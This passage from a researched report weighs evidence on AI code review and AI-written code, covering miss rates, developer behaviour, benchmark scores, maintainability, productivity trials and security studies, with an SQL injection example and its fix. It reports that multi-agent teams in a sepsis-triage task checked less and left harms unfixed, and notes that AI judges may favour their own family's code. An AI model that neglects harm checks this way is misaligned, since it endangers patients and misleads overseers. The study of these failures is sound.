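When 10 submissions are faulty, asking the AI reviewer for an explanation and a fix adds two false rejections but also produces about nine working fixes. That seems worthwhile if a developer reads the review, but not if the project uses only the verdict. Even then, about 35% of the rejections would be of correct code, compared with 12% if 30 submissions were faulty.

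Developers should test the fixes before applying them. When the models rejected correct code, 35 of their 121 proposed fixes (29%) broke it or did not run. Farrag also tried OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which could run programs. It caught all 157 faulty programs but rejected 18% of the 143 labelled correct, some of which may have had undiscovered faults. In nearly all the reviews where it ran any code, it ran only its own rewrite, so it did not test whether the submitted program failed. A project should therefore ask an AI reviewer for a specific input that makes the submitted code fail, then run the code on that input.

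### Faults that have already passed the tests

A miss rate of 1% would justify letting AI approve changes alone if it held for real changes. But the faulty programs in Farrag's study were short functions that mostly failed their own tests, so a project's automatic checks would have stopped many of them before review. The relevant figure for the model of released faults is the reviewer's miss rate on faults that get past those checks.

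*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested this more directly. It used 90 patches (small code changes) that AI agents had written for Django, a Python framework for websites. All 90 passed the tests in SWE-bench, but stronger tests or closer inspection found 55 of them wrong. Three of Anthropic's models each reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The models could read Django's code and run their own tests.

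| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 (67%) | 2 | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 (45%) | 2 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 36 (65%) | 2 | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | $0.027 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 (49%) | 3 | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 (78%) | 2 | $0.002 |
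| Haiku 5.5, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | $0.004 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 (51%) | 4 | $0.008 |

Higher effort settings helped every model, though Opus gained almost nothing beyond medium. The choice of model mattered less than one might expect. Haiku, the smallest model, caught nearly as many wrong patches at high effort as Opus did at medium, for about a twelfth of the price.

Using both models would not have solved the problem, because they mostly caught the same patches. If the project had rejected every patch that either model rejected, 21 of the 55 wrong patches would still have gotten through, compared with about 13 if the models' misses had been unrelated. Both models come from the same company, and the experiment did not test whether another company's model would have caught different patches.

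The figures may make the models look worse than they are, because the stronger tests come from Django's official fixes and sometimes require more than the bug report does. An AI model that judged the 55 patches afterwards found that the report clearly required the tested behaviour for only 6 and did not require it for 32. Opus at medium effort accepted one of the 6, but 6 patches are too few to give a reliable rate.

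Django may also be an unusual case because its fixes are public, and Opus could often reproduce the official fix from memory. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches for bugs whose fix it could recall completely, but 27% for bugs whose fix it recalled in part. The bugs with completely recalled fixes may be harder to review, or Opus may have accepted patches because they resembled the fix it remembered.

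In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the model's written comment described the fault. A person who reads the comment can ask whether the fault matters, but a system that merges on "pass" discards it. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose software uses an AI reviewer as a gate, so they had little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of AI reviewers.

AI can also miss faults in a company's own code. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested openly available models on changes that had caused real losses at a video company. The most sensitive setup found 42% of the faults, but about 91% of its comments were false alarms. Those models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. Filtering out doubtful comments often removed real findings too. With the largest model, the filter cut false alarms from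 88% to 75% of comments, but it also cut the share of faults found from 31% to 20%.

### How people work with AI comments

A person who reads an AI review first may look mainly at the code it flags. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024) tested this with 29 experienced developers, who completed 72 reviews of small programs with planted problems. They worked alone in a third of the reviews, started from ChatGPT's comments in another third, and in the rest started from a perfect list of the planted problems, presented as AI's work.

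ChatGPT's comments contained 42% of the problems planted in the code, on average. Developers who started from those comments typically ended up with half of the problems, so they added little to what ChatGPT had found. Developers who worked alone also typically found half. Those who started from ChatGPT's comments commented on fewer parts of the code than those who worked alone, and they reported a larger number of minor issues but not of serious ones.

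The comments also didn't save time. Reviews took 42 minutes on average without AI, 56 with ChatGPT's comments and 57 with the perfect list, although these differences could be due to chance. Even correct comments take time to read and verify. Today's models would find more of the planted problems, so the totals are out of date. However, developers might rely more on better comments, since they kept almost everything in the perfect list.

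Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI review only after the person has finished, but most developers in another study preferred to see it first, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) reports that study, in which ten developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish company that makes software for connected vehicles, each reviewed two real pull requests. AI supplied a summary and comments at the start of one review and only answered questions during the other. Some developers preferred to ask questions when they already knew the code well.

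Several also saw the danger. One worried about missing other issues while concentrating on the AI's suggestions, and suggested looking for issues alone before asking AI for more. Another said of automatic checks in general that "if they're not good enough, you stop reading them". The researchers studied preferences and did not count faults, so their results don't show that reading the AI review first is safe.

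Developers' reactions to CodeRabbit, a popular AI review tool, suggest how much unnecessary checking AI review comments cause. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that developers had replied to in 239 GitHub projects. Developers accepted 36.4% of them, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%.

In 42% of the rejections, the developer had made a deliberate compromise or preferred another style, so the rejected comment was not necessarily wrong. But about a quarter of all the comments with replies reported a problem that the developer said did not exist. In one case, CodeRabbit warned that a page would keep loading more results forever, and the developer explained that the server decides when to stop.

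These percentages do not measure CodeRabbit's accuracy. Developers replied to only about 9% of its comments and may have acted on or ignored the rest. They can also dismiss a warning wrongly. The data end in September 2025, and the share of accepted comments had been rising by about half a percentage point a month.

### When AI reviews AI

An AI reviewer may be too lenient on code that AI wrote. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of AI judges in software engineering, warns that a model may favour code from its own family because the style is similar. The effect may be small. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two models chose feedback by smaller models of their own family 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points more often than other judges did. However, that experiment measured which comments on stories the models preferred, not whether they would approve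 faulty code.

Missing knowledge is probably a bigger problem than favouritism, and a second model may have the same gap. In another of Zietsman's tests, Claude reviewed a function from its own model family that used the wrong method to calculate intermediate rates. In all five reviews, it raised the issue of whether the data were sorted but declared the calculation correct.

Adding more agents can even reduce checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but no program could do both.

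With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two versions of Opus, and 5 points or less with two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps ranged from 3 to 17 points, and Mythos Preview had the smallest. A good result from one agent, or from a team on another task, therefore does not show how well a team will do on a given task.

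The paper attributes much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each agent worked on its own part, so the teams tested the complete program less often and found less of the harm. When they did find harm, they were less likely to fix it. A statistical analysis linked 84% of the gap to these three differences, though the link was weaker for the news task.

Reviews between agents did not reliably help. The researchers tried giving each programmer a separate reviewer, having the programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The teams did best when one agent was responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change any file, and the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work. This brought their results close to the single agent's, with one partial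 exception on the news task.

The experiment used only Claude models and measured how agents balance safety against cost, not how many coding faults they catch. Still, it gives a project good reason not to count three AI approvals as three checks. If the club uses several agents, one should run the whole booking process and be responsible for the result. But an agent that can change any file is also an author, so something else would have to check its changes. The club could let it block a merge instead, although the experiment did not test that.

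### What to let AI decide

The Django experiment can be used to estimate roughly what each arrangement would do. Suppose 100 changes have passed the tests and 17 of them are wrong, about the share Shen and colleagues calculated for Django patches. The table applies the error rates of Opus at medium effort to these changes.

| Arrangement | Changes a person reads | Wrong changes that merge unread | Correct changes AI turns away |
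|---|---|---|---|
| AI comments, a person decides | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| AI returns what it rejects, a person reads the rest | 86 | 0 | 5 |
| AI clears what it accepts, a person reads the rest | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| AI approves alone | 0 | 8 | 5 |

The evidence best supports having AI comment and a person decide, as Fedora's rule on final judgement also requires. The person can use the AI's comments as well as its verdict, and can supply facts that are not in the code. Wrong changes can still be merged despite the zeros in the third column, because people miss faults too.

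Letting AI return changes to their authors is also defensible, provided authors can appeal to a person. It saves the maintainer only 14 of the 100 readings, but 9 of those 14 changes are wrong, and the maintainer doesn't have to deal with them.

Letting AI clear changes saves far more time, which appeals to projects with few reviewers. If the club's only maintainer would otherwise approve everything unread, letting AI decide would reduce the number of wrong changes merged from 17 to 8. But the maintainer could get the same benefit by treating each AI rejection as a block and spending any remaining time on payments and logins. Merging on AI's approval alone makes sense only where mistakes are easy to correct, as in the help pages.

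Reviewing also teaches people the code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), an analysis of software developers' writing on the subject, found that developers expect full automation to speed up review but disagree about its effect on quality and security. It also warns that automation removes the practice that teaches people to review. If a club lets AI approve every change for two years, it may have nobody left who can judge a change to the login code.

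For code like that, the reviewer should write down their own findings before opening the AI's comments. This won't save time, but the comments can then help catch what the reviewer missed without having influenced where they looked. For a large, low-risk change in unfamiliar code, reading the AI's summary first is a reasonable convenience.

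## AI as author of core code: wrong behaviour and upkeep

Many role rules are strictest about the code that ships. Whether that makes sense depends on how often AI-written code does the wrong thing, whether somebody else can still change the code a year later, and how much time a project loses by having people write everything.

### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

Suppose a member tells a sports club that its site charges £200 for 10 sessions instead of £190. An agent changes `>` to `>=` in the pricing function and adds a test for 10 sessions, and every test passes. But the receipt page has its own copy of the calculation, with the same mistake. The next member to book 10 sessions pays £190 and gets a receipt for £200. A maintainer who knows the site would send the change back and probably ask for both pages to use one function.

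FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, is meant to grade changes as such a maintainer would. For *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some of their criteria are blocking, so a change that fails one scores zero. Other changes get a weighted score based on how many of the criteria they meet. Many criteria cover things the request does not mention but an agent could infer from the existing code. A good change fixes a bug everywhere it occurs, reuses functions the project already has, follows its conventions and includes tests that would catch a real mistake.

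Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At least 49.1% of its changes, and probably more, passed every blocking criterion, because a change that passes them all can still lose points elsewhere. The score is therefore not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. If the passing changes scored 85% on average, for example, about 58% of all changes passed. The rest, somewhere between a third and a half, had at least one problem that the task's author considered serious enough to reject the whole change.

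A project cannot use that figure to estimate its own share of faulty changes. The developers chose difficult tasks, and the criteria cover design as well as behaviour, so some rejected changes may have worked. Human-written code might not meet every criterion either. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Cognition's checks often found unusual cases that the original solutions handled badly, and in one project an agent found a security flaw in code that people had already accepted.

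The new version of the benchmark separates the models far more than the previous one did:

| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition's own model) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Kimi K3 scored about 10 points less than Opus on the older tasks and 28 points less on the new ones. The new version has 43% more blocking criteria, but its reference solutions also change 67% more files on average, so stricter grading explains only part of the wider gap. A project rule that AI may write core code therefore covers systems that differ a great deal, and an easier test can make them look more alike.

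### Why tests overstate what an author can do

Most coding benchmarks describe the task in detail. Cognition gives an example from Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the agent must write a faster version of a program that compares networks. The instructions list what to build and what to leave out, describe the cases that the hidden tests cover, and require the new program to be at least 5,000 times as fast. The task is hard, but the agent doesn't have to guess what anyone wants. A bug report from a club member leaves out nearly all of these details.

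Comparing scores across benchmarks does not isolate the effect of maintainers' criteria, because the tasks also differ in difficulty. In the results that accompany Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 89.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 53.3% on FrontierCode 1.1, but it scored only 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4, which has no maintainer's criteria. The Django patches in the previous section, about 17% of which were wrong although they passed the benchmark's tests, are better evidence because the researchers judged the same patches twice.

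How companies train models may help explain the gap. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. This works well when a program can do the scoring, for example by running tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, points out that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Upkeep is one such case, because it takes a long time to confirm whether a change will make next year's work easier.

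Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. On METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours, meaning that they complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse on work that depended on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

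Writing core code requires both solving problems with checkable answers and making decisions without them. Once somebody has said what a refund deadline means, a programmer can check that the code calculates it correctly on the night the clocks go forward, but there is no such check for whether the deadline should also apply to court transfers. Even on tasks with checkable answers, a model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks of that length. A club that uses the code to run its payments needs a much higher success rate, or a check that catches the failures.

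### Success by kind of task

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is the source of the success rates mentioned earlier for agents doing real work inside the company. The agents did best at monitoring training runs (79%) and worst at writing the code that runs finished models for users (25%). Monitoring a run means watching for problems and may involve no lasting code, whereas the code that runs the models is clearly core code. The two tasks therefore differ in role as well as difficulty.

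The agents also fail more often on longer tasks. According to EconoTimes, in October they finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise does not measure ability alone. If researchers learned to keep the tasks the agents were likely to fail, the success rate would rise even with the same model.

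A task counts as unsuccessful in these rates when a person had to step in, which is what a careful project would want if the agent was going wrong. A successful task may still contain a mistake that nobody has noticed yet, so the rates do not measure faults. A project can still use them to see where it would need people on hand. If it gives agents work like OpenAI's serving code, it should expect somebody to intervene in about three out of four tasks.

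### Which changes maintainers accept

Public pull requests record what maintainers decided about agents' work, at least up to November 2025. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues counted how many of the agents' closed pull requests in popular Python projects ended in a merge:

| Agent | Merged | Closed without merging | Share merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 5,451 | 606 | 90% |
| Claude Code | 166 | 53 | 76% |
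| GitHub Copilot | 874 | 385 | 69% |
| Cursor | 291 | 250 | 54% |
| Devin | 512 | 843 | 38% |

Overall, maintainers merged 77%, but Codex accounts for almost two thirds of the pull requests. Without it, the share falls to about 55%.

Maintainers generally merged narrow, clearly defined changes more often than changes that required a broad understanding of the project. The difference shrank in the last quarter of each project's period of agent use. The share of each agent's changes that maintainers merged stayed fairly steady over that period, so there is little sign that projects and agents got better at working together. The topic categories are rough because the researchers used software to sort the pull requests.

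The table does not show that Codex writes better code than Devin. The agents worked in different projects, on different tasks and for different people. The researchers also identified Devin by its own GitHub account, but Codex by the name of the branch that held the change. A developer can open a pull request from such a branch after reviewing the work, and may have discarded failures first. If so, part of Codex's 90% is due to the developer's screening.

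The choice of tasks can even reverse a comparison. Suppose maintainers merge 90% of agents' easy changes and 95% of people's, and 40% of agents' hard changes and 60% of people's. If agents submit 90 easy changes and 10 hard ones, while people submit 40 easy and 60 hard, maintainers merge 85 of the agents' 100 changes and only 74 of the people's. Someone who looked only at the totals would conclude that agents write better code, even though people did better on both easy and hard changes. These numbers are invented, but agents in this study did work mostly on repetitive, well-structured tasks.

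The same problem affects the study's more reassuring result, that agents' merged changes led to later bugs no more often than people's. We can't predict from it what would happen if agents also got the hard jobs. To find out, researchers would have to assign tasks to agents and people at random and then follow the code for months.

A rejected pull request doesn't prove that the code was faulty either, because maintainers also reject pull requests when somebody else has fixed the bug, they don't want the feature, or nobody has answered their questions.

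### Can other people maintain the code?

Code can work and still be hard to maintain. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of this. Of its 151 participants, 95% were professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, each new participant received one of the resulting programs at random and had to extend it without AI. The researchers published their plan before they began, which made it harder to choose an analysis afterwards that favoured a particular result.

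They found no significant difference between the two kinds of code in how long the second group took or in the quality of what it wrote. They measured quality partly with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when code contains patterns known to make it hard to follow. (Borg works for CodeScene, which produces the score.) CodeHealth doesn't measure whether a program does the right thing. For example, a discount function that wrongly uses `>` instead of `>=` is just as easy to read as the correct version.

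A null result from an experiment of this size can rule out a large effect but not a small one. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the participants were in the second phase, that half of those worked on AI-assisted code, and that their times typically differed from the average by 40%. If AI-assisted code had taken twice as long to extend, the experiment would almost certainly have shown it. A slowdown of about 26% would have had an 80% chance of reaching significance, and a slowdown of 10% only about a 20% chance.

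Even a 10% slowdown in later work could cancel out the time AI saves. In the first phase, the people with AI finished in 30.7% less time at the median, although they were not part of the randomised comparison. On a feature that takes 10 hours by hand, that saves about three hours. If extending the feature would otherwise take other developers 30 hours, a 10% slowdown would add three hours. The experiment does not show whether this happens. It also does not rule out a small benefit, and Borg and colleagues saw a slight improvement in CodeHealth when the original author was used to working with AI. They describe any gains in speed or quality as at most small and highly uncertain.

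The experiment's age limits it more than its size does. It ran in late 2024, when assistants mostly completed lines and answered questions, and the developer was closely involved in writing every function. An agent can now write the whole feature while its user does something else. The students in the web-page experiment by Balepur and colleagues understood their own code less well after working with an agent, and an author who doesn't understand the code can't explain it to the next person. Borg and colleagues also warn that because AI makes code easy to generate, a project can end up with far more of it to maintain, a risk that one extension of one program would not reveal.

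However, the second group had to work without AI, which few maintainers now do. An agent may navigate untidy code faster than a person. A club with a single volunteer should still ask whether that volunteer could repair the booking system during an outage at the AI company.

The experiment therefore does not support banning AI assistance on the grounds that it produces unmaintainable code. But it gives only weak support to letting agents write core code alone, because no participant let them do so.

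### What a ban costs in time

In METR's best-known trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in their own projects between February and June 2025, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval (the range of effects compatible with the data) from 2% to 39%. This result is often quoted as proof that AI makes programmers slower. Fortune reported that the developers had expected AI to speed them up. Afterwards, they still thought it had made them about 20% faster.

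That result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR began a repeat in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers its estimates unreliable.

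Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which was a problem for the study. Some refused to take part because they would have been barred from using it on a randomly chosen half of their tasks. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back certain tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept the restriction.

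In a hypothetical case, a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to one hour each and makes no difference to the others, so it reduces the total from 40 hours to 25. But the developer does not want to risk having to do the first five by hand, and submits only the other five. The trial then finds that AI saves no time. Because of this effect, METR believes its figures probably understate the real saving.

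Agents also made time measurements unreliable. Some developers started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited, and found it hard to say how long the first had taken. Others said that the quality of their finished work, or the number of tests and amount of documentation they wrote, differed depending on whether they had AI.

Neither trial counted faults, so they cannot settle whether AI should write core code, but they help show what a project might lose by forbidding it. If paid developers turn down work on tasks of their own choosing because they would have to do half of it without AI, a volunteer project that bans AI authorship will probably lose some contributors, and others will break the rule quietly. A club might accept those losses to keep AI out of its login code, which rarely changes. Banning AI from everything it ships would lead to much greater losses, and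 the experiment on upkeep showed no clear benefit from doing so.

### Different rules for different parts of the code

None of this research randomly assigned some parts of a codebase to AI and others to people. Still, there is fairly consistent evidence that results vary with the kind of task. Maintainers merge agents' narrow, well-defined changes more readily, OpenAI's agents succeed far more often at some jobs than at others, and even the best models often fail criteria that include unstated requirements. These findings do not show that AI's safety depends on which part of the codebase it works in.

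A project should therefore look first at how much of the requirement somebody has written down in a testable form. At the sports club, a function that turns "14/03/2026" into "14 March 2026" has an obvious right answer for every date, so an agent can write it with little risk. A new rule for cancelling tournament bookings depends on what the committee wants, what the club has promised its members and how refunds already work. An agent can write that too, but only after a person has settled those questions and written a few worked examples.

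The other consideration is how much harm a mistake would do and how soon someone would notice. This comes from the safety standards, not the studies of AI, and it applies to human authors too. A wrong date on the club's noticeboard page annoys people until somebody reports it, but a fault in the payment code can take money from members for months. It makes sense to require a person who can explain each change to such code line by line, whether a human or an AI wrote it. Whether the login code needs a stricter rule still depends largely on security, which tests of ordinary behaviour barely check.

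The one advantage of a rule by folder, such as "No agent may change anything under payments", is that a script can enforce it. Under a rule such as "agents may do well-specified work", people can disagree about whether each task qualifies. A maintainer can get some of the same clarity by labelling issues, much as LLVM does for beginners, and marking an issue "open to agents" once it includes the expected results for ordinary and edge cases.

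Sorting code by folder can also miss some of the risk. The club's date function probably sits in a folder of small helpers that nobody thinks of as sensitive. If the refund code uses it to work out the deadline, an agent that tries to simplify the function can change who gets money back without editing any file in the payments folder. The stricter rule has to cover whatever the payment code depends on, and the club's own refund tests should run on every change, including changes to the helpers.

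## AI as author of core code: security flaws

A security flaw usually does no harm until somebody exploits it, so tests of ordinary behaviour rarely reveal it. Suppose the sports club's site has a page where members type a booking code to see their booking, and the core author writes this function:

```python
def find_booking(db, code):
    query = "SELECT name, court, time FROM bookings WHERE code = '" + code + "'"
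    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The function pastes whatever the visitor types into a command in SQL, the language that most databases use. A valid code returns the right booking, a wrong code returns nothing, and so does an empty one. All three tests pass. Then an attacker types `x' OR '1'='1` into the box. The first quotation mark ends the code early, and the database receives this:

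```sql
SELECT name, court, time FROM bookings WHERE code = 'x' OR '1'='1'
```

Since 1 always equals 1, the page lists every booking with the member's name. This attack is called SQL injection. To prevent it, the author can put a placeholder in the command and send the code separately:

```python
    query = "SELECT name, court, time FROM bookings WHERE code = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (code,)).fetchall()
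```

The database now treats the visitor's text only as data. Both versions pass the same three tests, so developers can't use those tests to tell them apart.

### Two early experiments

The best-known evidence against AI includes a similar task. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five short security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Thirty-three had an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model, and 14 worked without AI. One task was to write a function that adds a student's name and age to a database. The researchers report that 36% of the AI group wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the group without AI, a difference that chance alone would produce about 4% of the time. However, their results table gives 21% for the group without AI. That would be three people rather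 than one, and with three the difference could easily be due to chance.

The AI group also did worse at signing messages, with 3% of its solutions secure, compared with 21% for the group without AI. But when the researchers combined all five tasks and adjusted for the participants' backgrounds, the overall effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The experiment raises concern about the assistants of 2022, but its evidence is weaker than commonly believed.

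Its findings about confidence were more consistent. On every task, people with the AI assistant rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Those who trusted the assistant least tended to write more secure answers, and 87% of secure answers differed substantially from the assistant's code.

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) reached a more reassuring result. The researchers asked 58 students to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, and gave half of the students a smaller Codex model that completed their code. They then read every submission for severe flaws and applied a test from medicine, which checks that a new drug's side effects are not worse than the old one's by more than a set margin. The AI group passed with a margin of 10%, meaning that if students without AI made 10 severe mistakes per thousand lines, those with it would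 make no more than 11.

C requires programmers to manage memory themselves, which creates many chances for flaws. One student accepted a suggestion that copied an item's name into a fixed-size buffer without checking the name's length. The function passed the basic tests, but a long enough name would overwrite adjacent memory. Still, 63% of the flaws in the AI group's programs were in code that the students wrote themselves.

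The two experiments disagree less than their headline results suggest. Perry and colleagues found no clear effect on security in their one C task either, perhaps because the assistant often answered in JavaScript and nobody copied its code directly. Looking back at the shopping-list experiment in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* (Sandoval, 2026), the lead researcher points out that people make so many mistakes in C, with or without AI, that a difference between the groups can disappear. The result could be the opposite for the server side of a website, where injection and login flaws are the main danger.

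### Experienced developers and newer tools

For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (March 2026) hired freelance developers to write part of a website in Python where users register, log in and manage a list of links. Of the 159 developers in the final sample, 53 had no AI, 53 had the free version of Google's Gemini and 53 had the paid version. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security, then checked the 138 working programs for five kinds of flaw.

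| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords stored insecurely | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Text from one visitor can run as code in another's browser | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Another website can send requests in a logged-in user's name | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Input not properly checked | 83% | 90% | 78% |

On average, participants avoided 1.8 of the five flaws without AI, 2.1 with free Gemini and 2.3 with paid Gemini. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.077), though the advantage of paid Gemini over no AI was close to significant (p = 0.065). The study therefore gives no sign that Gemini made code less secure, and it may have failed to detect a modest benefit. The comparison is also less reliable than a simple random split, because the researchers excluded 30 people who broke their group's rules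 on AI, and 12 programs in the free group did not work, compared with three in the paid group.

Programming experience had a significant effect. About five more years of it raised the odds of avoiding a flaw by 43% according to the paper's text, or by 23% according to its table. But experience accounted for only about 4% of the variation in scores, so it is a poor guide to the security of any one person's code. People who reported experience with security did no better than the rest. A project that lets only senior developers change its login code would probably avoid some flaws, but it would still need to check their work.

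*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, July 2026) studied how 44 professional developers used security APIs, the ready-made functions programmers use for jobs such as encryption. Each developer completed two tasks in Java, one with GitHub Copilot running on GPT-4o and one without AI. The easier task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The harder one was to let a program count a user's unread Gmail messages through OAuth, a system that grants access without revealing the password.

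Everyone completed the easier task. On the harder one, 20 of the 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of the 22 without it, and they took an average of 23 minutes instead of 62. But no solution to either task was fully secure. For the encrypted connection, for example, nobody checked that the certificate belonged to the server they meant to reach, so an attacker with a valid certificate for another site could intercept the data.

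No solution was fully secure, so the share of secure programs could not show whether Copilot helped. The counts of individual flaws differed only slightly. Two developers without Copilot sent login data unencrypted and none with it did, but that is too few cases to draw a conclusion. Even if the flaw rate doesn't change, more insecure programs go into use if AI doubles the number of programs that work and all of them are insecure.

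| Study | Participants | Work | AI | Security with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 47, mostly students | Five short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C | Codex | Worse on some tasks |
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students | Shopping list in C | Smaller Codex model | At most 10% more severe flaws |
| Jost and colleagues | 159 developers, mostly freelancers | Login and link pages in Python | Free or paid Gemini | Slightly better, not significant |
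| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | Encrypted connection and Gmail access in Java | Copilot with GPT-4o | No fully secure solution with or without AI |

The tasks, languages, models and participants all differed between the studies, so nobody can say which of them explains the different results. In a 2024 study by Owura Asare and colleagues, 25 people wrote C with and without Copilot, which improved security only on the harder of two problems. Both studies from 2026 found poor results for people working alone. Judging by these studies, if a rule keeps AI out of the login code, the human who writes it will probably also leave flaws in it.

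### When an agent writes the whole program

In 2022, Hammond Pearce and colleagues found security flaws in about 40% of the programs that Copilot wrote for scenarios chosen to be risky. Sandoval objects to using such figures to judge developers who work with AI, because people reject or rewrite many suggestions before the code ships. This objection is weaker when an agent builds an application and nobody reads the code.

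*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) tested whether coding agents write safer code when asked to. Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex CLI (running GPT-5.5) each built 100 small and medium-sized web applications twice. The two requests for each application were identical except that one ended with a paragraph of security requirements, such as placeholders in database queries, strong password storage and checks that users can change only their own data. Andročec then ran the same scanning tools on all 400 applications.

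| Result | Without the paragraph | With the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner findings per application | 20.1 | 13.5 |
| High-severity findings in the applications' own code, total | 103 | 54 |
| High-severity warnings about outside packages, total | 198 | 344 |
| Outside packages listed per application | 3.1 | 6.4 |

After adjustment for the tool, language and complexity, the paragraph cut findings by 35%, with an uncertainty range of 29% to 40%, and worked about equally well with both agents. Warnings about packages rose because the agents installed twice as many, some of them unnecessary. Among JavaScript applications whose description mentioned no users or accounts, 95% of those built with the paragraph included a package for logins or sessions, compared with 45% of those built without it. The agents apparently treated some of the requirements as requests for new features.

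Three packages accounted for all the high-severity warnings that came from additions to the package list. Of the applications built with the paragraph, 12 used only alternatives to these packages and had no such warnings. The 67 that used at least one of the three averaged about five each. The agents chose the packages themselves, so other differences between the applications may have contributed, but a project could reasonably name the packages it wants as well as the protections.

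The paragraph may help less with an existing program, so a club that adds features to a running site may not see the one-third reduction. Much of the improvement came from settings that an agent chooses once at the start, such as how the site protects its cookies. Andročec contrasts this result with SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests for existing projects, where only 11.8% of the strongest agent's solutions were secure and hints about possible flaws did not solve the problem.

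### Giving the agent explicit requirements

A standard security paragraph asks for the same protections whatever the program does. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, October 2026) tested a more specific method. Software matched the words of each task to a security manual and gave the AI the relevant requirements before it wrote any code. On DualGauge, a benchmark of short Python tasks, the number of programs that passed every security test rose from 26 of 59 (44%) to 46 (78%). The uncertainty range for this improvement is about 19 to 48 percentage points.

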